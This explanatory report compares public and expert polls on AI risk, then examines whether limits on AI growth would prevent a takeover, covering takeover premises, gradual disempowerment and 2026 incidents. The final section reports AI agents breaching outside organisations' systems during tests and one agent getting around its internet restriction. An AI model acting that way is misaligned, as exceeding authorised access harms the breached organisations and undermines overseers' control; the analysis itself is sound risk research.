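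The same effect could apply to experts. They are more used to small probabilities, but an expert who answers 3% may also be choosing a small round number. If so, the experts' figures are less precise than they look, though it seems unlikely that changing the format would shift them nearly as much.

Pew's 2024 surveys included a more recent question about harm, and they avoided numbers altogether. Pew asked how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" over the next 20 years:

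| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very likely | 35% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 32% | 30% |
| Not too or not at all likely | 18% | 46% |
| Not sure | 14% | 4% |

The public was clearly more pessimistic, but half of the experts also thought major harm was at least somewhat likely. "Major harm" could mean a wave of fraud, a deadly accident or the end of civilisation, and experts may have set a higher threshold for it than the public did. The result supports the view that the public expects more harm from AI than experts do, but it doesn't show that the public thinks extinction is more likely.

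*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a later round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, describes questions to experts, superforecasters and the public about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and as a direct result of AI. The tournament used the same 10% threshold. Asking all three groups about a defined death toll is a much better way to compare their views than using separate polls, because "major harm" and "high risk" mean different things to different people. But these are not forecasts of extinction, and the public sample is still unusually engaged.

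### Why poll shares and probabilities don't match

A poll usually gives the share of people who hold a view, while an expert survey usually gives the probability that a typical expert assigns to an outcome. In The Argument's 2026 poll, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. Because these percentages measure different things, they don't show that the public is about five times as worried as the experts.

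Suppose 27 of every 100 voters put the chance of extinction at 70%, the other 73 put it at 1%, and a group of experts all put it at 10%.

| | Imagined voters | Imagined experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share who call extinction likely | 27% | 0% |
| Median probability | 1% | 10% |
| Mean probability | About 20% | 10% |

The median is the answer of the person in the middle, and here the middle voter is one of the 73. By the median, the experts are ten times as worried as the voters. By the mean, the voters are about twice as worried as the experts, and only voters call extinction likely. Someone could therefore choose a figure to support the claim that the public is hysterical or the claim that it is complacent.

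Nobody knows what probabilities the 27% of voters had in mind, or what the other voters would have said. The 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll suggests that many people use "likely" for things that merely could happen. The public's true median might be 1% or 15%.

The confusion had consequences in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that an online panic followed when millions of people discovered that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Each of those numbers is one person's estimate. A reader who remembered the 27% from the poll might have thought that the public and the researchers roughly agreed, which may be true but can't be inferred from those numbers.

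Even specialists in forecasting can confuse the share of people who choose an answer with the probability that the answer is correct. In an early survey round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. It first presented their answers as the probability of each scenario. But a panelist could expect 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" while being almost certain that progress would not be rapid. Readers pointed out the error in comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its report.

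The institute's question about general AI also depends on the panel's opinions, because it is about when most panelists will agree that such a system exists. A system could meet the definition for a year or two before most of them agreed that it did, so the dates may be slightly later than those the panelists would give for the technology itself.

To compare the public and experts fairly, a pollster would need to ask both for a probability in the same format and over the same period, then publish the full spread of answers. AI Impacts did part of this by reporting how many researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A poll could easily report the same share for the public. Politico's September 2026 poll instead offered a "moderate" chance as an answer, without telling respondents whether 10% counts as moderate.

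### Whether the public overrates what AI can do

People who work in technology sometimes dismiss public fear by saying that ordinary people think AI is more capable than it is. The paired surveys mostly point the other way. In 2024, Pew asked both groups whether the AI of the day would do better or worse than people whose job it is to do various tasks. These shares said it would do better:

| Task | Public | Experts |
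|---|---|---|
| Driving someone from one place to another | 19% | 51% |
| Providing customer service | 19% | 42% |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 26% | 41% |
| Deciding who gets a loan | 19% | 41% |
| Writing a news story | 19% | 33% |
| Deciding who gets parole | 10% | 20% |
| Making a hiring decision | 11% | 19% |
| Writing a song | 14% | 16% |

Experts rated AI higher on all eight tasks, partly because between 16% and 29% of the public, depending on the task, said they weren't sure. Without those people, experts still rated AI higher on every task except writing songs, where the two groups were about even. For driving, the shares become 25% of the public and 54% of experts.

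Forecasts show the same pattern. In Pew's surveys, 74% of experts and 17% of the public thought it very or extremely likely that AI would make people more productive over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's public sample expected later dates and a smaller effect by 2040 than its experts did. The people Meikle surveyed in 2017 also underestimated AI.

The public was not necessarily wrong about the eight tasks, because experts can overrate their own field and Pew did not test any AI systems. Answers about time horizons can be checked more reliably because METR measures them. Both groups underestimated progress on time horizons, the public by more.

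The best evidence for the claim comes from Pew's surveys, in which 40% of the public and 25% of experts thought it very or extremely likely that AI would "think on its own" within 20 years. If people took this to mean consciousness, many of them expect something that most experts doubt. But they may have meant only that AI would act without instructions, which AI agents were doing within two years.

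People's dates for advanced AI seem to depend so much on how they are asked that one survey can't establish that the public expects too much. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, about half of adults expected superhuman AI within five years, far sooner than the panel's experts expect general AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute's public sample thought it would take until 2037 for AI to manage a day's software work with 80% reliability, which requires much less than superhuman ability. The two groups of respondents may also have differed.

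Americans rated AI's performance lower than experts did but expected more harm from it, which suggests that the public's fear of AI does not come mainly from a high opinion of its abilities. These views are compatible. A person who thinks AI drives badly has more reason to worry about companies putting it on the road, and a worker who doubts that AI would do her job well may still expect to lose the job if she thinks her employer will find AI cheaper.

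That explanation works better for accidents and lost jobs than for a takeover, which would require very capable machines. Pew did not ask either group whether AI could speed up its own development or take power from people. The public may view AI's ability to do those things quite differently from its ability to handle loans and medical diagnoses.

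## Whether limits on growth would prevent a takeover

Limits on growth would make a sudden AI takeover less likely but would not rule out a takeover, because people could lose control even to AI that improves slowly. The limits affect how fast AI improves and how capable it becomes, but a takeover also depends on the goals of AI systems, how they get power and whether people stop them.

### The argument in six premises

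Written out as an argument, the popular fear goes like this:

1. AI systems come to do AI research without people.
2. That research speeds up.
3. AI passes human ability by a wide margin before any limit stops it.
4. Some AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended.
5. Their greater ability gives them the power to override people.
6. People fail to notice this or to stop it in time.
7. So AI systems take over.

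Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all six are true is then about 26%. If evidence about limits cut the chance of premise 3 to 20%, the total would fall to about 7%. Limits could therefore greatly weaken this argument without affecting premises 4 to 6, but they might not make other routes to a takeover any less likely.

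*The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), gives a careful version of the first three premises. He argued that people will build AI as intelligent as an average person within centuries, that AI will surpass the most intelligent people within decades of that, and that superintelligence will follow within further decades. His argument concludes only that superintelligence will exist, so a person could accept all of it and still reject premises 4 to 6.

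Chalmers made each step conditional on there being no "defeaters", by which he meant anything that keeps people or AI systems from using their ability to build more intelligent systems. He grouped the possible obstacles into three kinds:

- Structural obstacles: human intelligence may be close to the highest possible, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or each improvement may bring a smaller one.
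- Correlation obstacles: AI may get better and better at something like programming without getting better at science, war or politics.
- Manifestation obstacles: people or AI systems may be able to build something more intelligent and not do it. A disaster or a shortage of energy or money could prevent them. People could also decide against it, governments could forbid it, or AI systems could decline to build their own successors.

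The physical and algorithmic limits that researchers study are mostly diminishing returns and resource shortages, so they matter mainly for premises 2 and 3. If AI never learns to judge which research is worth doing, premise 1 fails too. Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thought that if anything prevented superintelligence, it would most likely be a lack of will to build it or a deliberate effort to stop it.

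### Where the ceiling would have to be

A ceiling on AI's abilities protects people only if it is close to human ability. Suppose that each generation of AI designs the next, and that the first gain is 10%. Where ability levels off depends on how quickly the gains shrink:

| Size of each gain compared with the last | Final ability compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times |
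| 99% | About 17,000 times |

Returns diminish and progress levels off in all three cases, but only the first stops near its starting point. Evidence that AI research has diminishing returns therefore doesn't show that AI will stay near the human level.

Superintelligence does not require endless growth either. As Chalmers points out, the gains only have to continue for long enough. If superintelligence meant a hundredfold improvement and each generation were 10% better than the last, 49 generations would be enough, even if the gains then stopped.

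There is no obvious reason why AI should stop improving near human ability. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest possible intelligence. But Narayanan and Kapoor think people are close to the limit in some areas, because much of what happens is unpredictable. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

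The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies to *AI as Normal Technology* in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that there is no single human level at which AI could get stuck, since the best person in a city usually outperforms the best in a village, and better methods keep raising the best human performance. Forecasting has improved since the 1980s because researchers first identified superforecasters and then learned to combine many people's forecasts. The group concedes that forecasting may not have much room left to improve.

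Persuasion looks like a worse example for Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests harder to believe, but doesn't refute it, because giving to charity isn't clearly against a person's interests.

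Even if AI could never become more intelligent than the best people, it would still have large advantages in speed and numbers. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, where the computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 50 times human speed, a copy would do a year's thinking in about a week. To protect people, a limit would have to restrict the number and speed of AI systems as well as their intelligence.

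### What slower growth would do

Slower growth would help even without a low ceiling on AI's abilities, because it would give people more time to find and correct faults. Ord lists several ways rapid self-improvement could be dangerous. AI could advance faster than safety research and society's understanding of it. Each new model could be so much stronger than the last that people would have no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A company a few months ahead could gain an overwhelming lead. A single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

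Suppose engineers need six months to find and fix a hidden fault in a model's aims. They can fix it in time if the model's successor takes a year to arrive, but if a new generation arrives every five weeks, AI systems will have built five more by then, and each may have inherited the fault. Chalmers expected AI systems to pass on their values, so one that valued scientific progress would build others that did too. Unintended aims could spread in the same way. Anthropic fears that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less understood as those models build their successors.

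The extra time is useful only if the public can see what is happening, and a shortage of computing power could make that harder. In ten of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers suggested that companies might keep their best research AI private because they would rather use scarce computing power for their own research than for customers. Twelve mentioned the wish to keep an advantage over competitors. But ten mentioned the need for revenue, which gives companies a reason to release their models.

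People may also notice the danger and continue anyway. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent superhuman AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but this would be hard to verify because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

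A 2026 statement reproduced by Clark asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Physical limits have one advantage over an agreement to pace research, because nobody can cheat on them. A worldwide chip shortage slows companies down whether or not they trust their rivals, though it hurts those with the fewest chips most.

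### Whether ability brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to premise 5. They argue that the effects of AI depend on its power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than on its intelligence. An AI system might understand finance better than any banker and still be unable to move a bank's money if the bank hasn't given it access to the accounts.

dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes a diagram in which they contrast two views of how people could lose control. On one view, more capable AI more or less automatically becomes more powerful, so safety depends on controlling it. On their own view, people and institutions decide how much power a capable system gets, and good rules and incentives can keep that amount small.

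Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 ways organisations use software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Institutions have good reason to be cautious, since one hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases.

The AI Futures Project thinks these are the wrong institutions to watch, because the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. The study shows that people will use AI without much official approval, but not that they give it power, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to do. The group's stronger point is that AI companies, the users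 who matter most for self-improvement, can adopt their own systems immediately.

A sufficiently capable system might also take power that nobody gave it. The AI Futures Project agrees that the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as audits and limited permissions, can work while AI is near human level and could help gain valuable time. But it compares relying on them against superintelligence to relying on a good password against a national intelligence service.

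This disagreement depends largely on premise 3. If a ceiling keeps AI close to human ability, ordinary security measures have a reasonable chance of controlling it. If AI gets far beyond people, nobody knows whether any safeguard would hold. Limits on growth therefore also matter to premise 5, but only if they stop AI's growth early enough.

Amodei gives another reason to doubt that intelligence turns quickly into power. He lists five factors that can hold back even a very intelligent system, and they would hinder a takeover to different degrees:

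| Factor | Example from Amodei | Would it hinder a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take time | Yes, if the plan needs experiments or new hardware, but less if it relies on hacking or persuasion |
| Need for data | Particle physicists lack data to choose between theories | Only somewhat, since data about people and computers is plentiful |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems are hard to predict | Yes, but it would also hinder the people resisting |
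| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials must meet legal requirements | Only if the AI system respects them |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Hardly |

Amodei says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, but that this may not be true of an unaligned one. So the protection from laws and customs depends partly on premise 4 being false. He also expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. He thinks that AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because other factors will limit what the extra intelligence can achieve.

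Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly about how quickly AI could do good, which may be harder than taking power. An AI system trying to take power only has to overcome people, who face most of the same limits it does, whereas one trying to cure cancer has to overcome biology. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader objects that nobody can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid these bottlenecks. That is true, but it isn't evidence that AI would get around any particular bottleneck.

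Chalmers's correlation obstacle also applies here, since an acceleration confined to AI research might bring little skill at strategy or at understanding people. Chalmers replies that a system very good at design might still be able to build another with the missing skills. This is plausible for skills that AI can practise on a computer, but less so for political judgement, which a system would have to learn from events that unfold over months or years.

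### Losing control without an explosion

People could also lose control gradually, even if none of the first three premises is true. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), the best-known version of this argument, argues that economies and governments have a reason to serve people's interests because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, every organisation has a reason to use it, because it may otherwise lose to competitors that do. Each decision to replace people with AI then reduces human influence a little. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what unemployed citizens want.

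*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way people could lose their independence without a hostile AI system or a sudden breakthrough. Widespread use of AI pushes them out of paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need. No single system causes this, so testing each model before its release would probably not reveal the danger. Most of the protection would have to come from how society uses AI and supports people who lose their jobs.

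Even though people would agree to many of the steps, this would be a takeover in the sense used here if AI systems ended up making the decisions that matter and people could no longer take those decisions back. People can choose every step and still not want the result, just as drivers who all choose to drive can cause a traffic jam that none of them wants.

A limit on AI ability slightly above the human level would not prevent gradual disempowerment, which only requires AI good and cheap enough to replace people in most roles. Limits could still help if they kept AI expensive or bad at important kinds of work. Slower progress would also give voters longer to respond.

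There are good reasons to doubt that the process would finish. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable because mass unemployment would give people a strong reason to intervene while they still had votes, and unrest could disrupt the construction that AI depends on. But a country that restricted AI might fall behind its rivals, so voters could hesitate to act even if they saw the problem clearly.

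Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), expect people to stay in charge because more and more jobs will consist of directing and controlling AI. Those jobs would keep people in charge only if the people doing them had the time and knowledge to overrule the AI they supervise. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck. Companies in that position can slow down, but they can also save money by reviewing less.

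Even without an intelligence explosion, people could also use AI to do harm, and more Americans worry about that than about AI acting alone. The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues also most often raised concerns about the concentration of power and about AI progress accelerating out of public view. If a small group used AI to seize control of a country, it would not be an AI takeover because people would still be in charge, but the difference might not matter much to everyone else.

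Limits on future growth would do little to prevent misuse of current AI. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks in a project meant to help defenders fix them. An attacker with a similar model could look for the same kind of vulnerability. Slower growth would still give defenders more time to repair their systems before attackers got a stronger model.

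### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems without their developers' permission. These incidents support the premise that AI systems can pursue aims nobody intended. They also give some support to the premises about power and about people noticing too late. They provide almost no evidence about whether AI research will speed up or how capable AI will become.

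The largest incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test. In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

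On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

Both companies then restricted their own work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models. Reuters later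 reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence for premise 4. Hundreds of agents attacked another company, though nobody at OpenAI wanted them to. But they seem to have been pursuing a narrow goal connected to the hacking test they were taking, and METR's account doesn't suggest that they wanted power for its own sake. Because the test involved hacking, the incident also can't show how often agents would break into other systems while doing ordinary office work.

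It also weakens the claim that AI gets only as much power as people choose to give it, because Hugging Face had not given the agents permission to enter its systems. Still, getting into a company's computers for three days is far from being able to override a government, or even to stop OpenAI from switching the agents off.

The evidence is mixed on whether people would notice in time. OpenAI didn't link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after the earliest of the tests in question. These delays were tolerable because the agents could do only limited damage, but similar delays would be much more dangerous with stronger AI. The companies did act once they understood what had happened, even though doing so hurt them somewhat.

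In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Newport blames OpenAI's negligence. He compares the test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one of them won't crash. He thinks the company took the risk because it saw the test as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. His explanation is compatible with the fear of a takeover, because hurried developers who test carelessly are one of the likelier reasons people might fail to stop a dangerous system in time.
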